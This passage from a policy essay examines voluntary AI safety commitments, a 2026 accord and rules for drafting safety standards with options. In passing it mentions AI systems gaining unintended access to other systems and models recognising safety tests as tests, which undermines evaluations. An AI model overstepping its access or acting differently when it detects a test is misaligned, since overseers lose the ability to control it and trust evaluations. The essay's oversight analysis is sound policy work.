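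But the study does show that the public could not tell from a signature alone whether a company would score 13% or 83%. The White House had not set up a system to monitor what the companies did.

The commitments also limited which models they covered. The first version covered only models more powerful than anything then on the market, including GPT-4, so a company whose models always trailed the leader could sign without having to do anything. When more companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. This brought in companies behind the leaders but still left out any new model weaker than an existing one from the same company.

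Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they had been met, apply to companies with the relevant role, and let the public check the result. For example, a company could publish a report after six months on what it had done about each commitment.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a new accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) lists internal monitoring as another of the accord's four layers and notes that federal legislation could follow.

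The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the accord also calls for protection against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026) was more skeptical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizing the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

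Independent audits are a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had none, but the value of an audit depends on what the auditor measures. Unless auditors apply the same standard, two companies with very different controls could both truthfully say they are following the accord. The same problem could remain under a common standard if it contained options and companies didn't have to disclose which ones they had implemented.

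### Rules for drafting better options

The cases suggest several rules for people who write AI safety standards, though none of them would have solved every problem.

#### A mandatory core

A standard should require any measure that protects outsiders from severe or irreversible harm, if there is a reasonably good way to carry it out. Drafters can leave the method open. For example, they could require outside evaluation for the most serious risks but let the evaluators decide how to test. For AI agents, the standard could require human approval of large payments.

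How a requirement is worded matters as much as whether it says "shall". A US appeals court accepted that M.D. Anderson had a "mechanism" for encryption even though it had unencrypted devices. Similarly, an AI developer could satisfy a clause requiring it to "have a process for evaluation" while leaving models unevaluated. The mandatory core should also be small, because otherwise companies with harmless products will avoid the standard, and nobody will benefit from the requirements they would have met.

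#### Options listed in the claim

A company should not be able to advertise compliance without stating which options it left out. This is the cheapest of the rules, and it would have helped the Dell customer most. A developer's claim under an improved EU code might read:

> Outside evaluation before release: cyberattacks, yes; biological weapons, yes; manipulation, no (similar-model exception). Model version: 15 July 2026.

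A bank could compare two developers' claims in a minute. Experience with HDMI suggests that somebody also has to check the lists and that resellers will shorten them. A public register, like the European Commission's list of signatories but with an entry for each model, would be harder to shorten, though it still couldn't include tests that nobody had thought of.

#### Published reasons

Under the US health data rules, a clinic keeps its reasons for leaving out a safeguard on file, where few people can challenge them. OpenAI published its reason for leaving out the disputed safeguards, and the Midas Project challenged it within days.

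Some reasons would help attackers or competitors if a company published them in full. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. That concern is legitimate, but readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing much of the support for them. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Standards could require a similar table from any company that withholds its reasons, so that readers know how much is missing.

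#### Outside judgement of conditions

When a safeguard is required only under some condition, someone other than the developer should decide whether the condition holds. HHS, the EU's drafters and OpenAI all left the first decision to the organisation that would save money or time by deciding that it does not.

METR's work suggests that an outsider can reach a different conclusion from the company's. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise the public version.

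Outsiders should also know when the condition itself changes. Anthropic said it had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. A company may have good reasons to update a threshold as it learns more, but it could also move one that its next model is about to cross.

This rule is expensive and there are few qualified evaluators, so it makes sense to reserve it for conditions that control the most important safeguards. For the other conditions, the developer could decide but would bear the burden of proof.

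#### No legal credit for unsafe options

The European Commission let manufacturers keep using EN 18031 but withheld the standard's legal benefit from products that owners could use without a password. Fryc found that some US states reward companies for following voluntary AI frameworks, and those states could copy this approach.

A state could, for example, deny the defence when an omitted control was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A company that chose not to have people approve its agent's payments would lose the defence if the agent paid the wrong person, but might keep it in a case about biased answers. This would give the company a financial reason to think carefully before omitting a control, while still allowing it to do so.

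The rule is less useful when nobody can tell whether the omitted control would have helped, as with a safety test that a model might have recognised as a test. It also needs a regulator or court that understands the technology. And it doesn't inform customers, who would still see the same claim on both security cameras.

#### Dates for making options mandatory

An option that exists because a method is new should come with a date for reconsidering it. Otherwise it can last for decades, as addressable encryption has in the US health data rules. A standards body can make an option mandatory once manufacturers are ready, as VESA did with image compression for devices with its faster links.

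HHS has shown that a date for discussion is easy to postpone. A better rule would make the option mandatory on a fixed date unless the standards body published its reasons for delay. For example, a clause on outside evaluation might become binding after 18 months unless too few evaluators were available.

Mueller and Yoo would probably object that a fixed date could lock in a method that no longer works. The danger is serious in AI, where a test may lose its value once models learn to recognise it. Drafters could reduce it by applying the date to the duty to have outsiders evaluate a risk, and listing the approved tests separately, with experts revising the list every few months.
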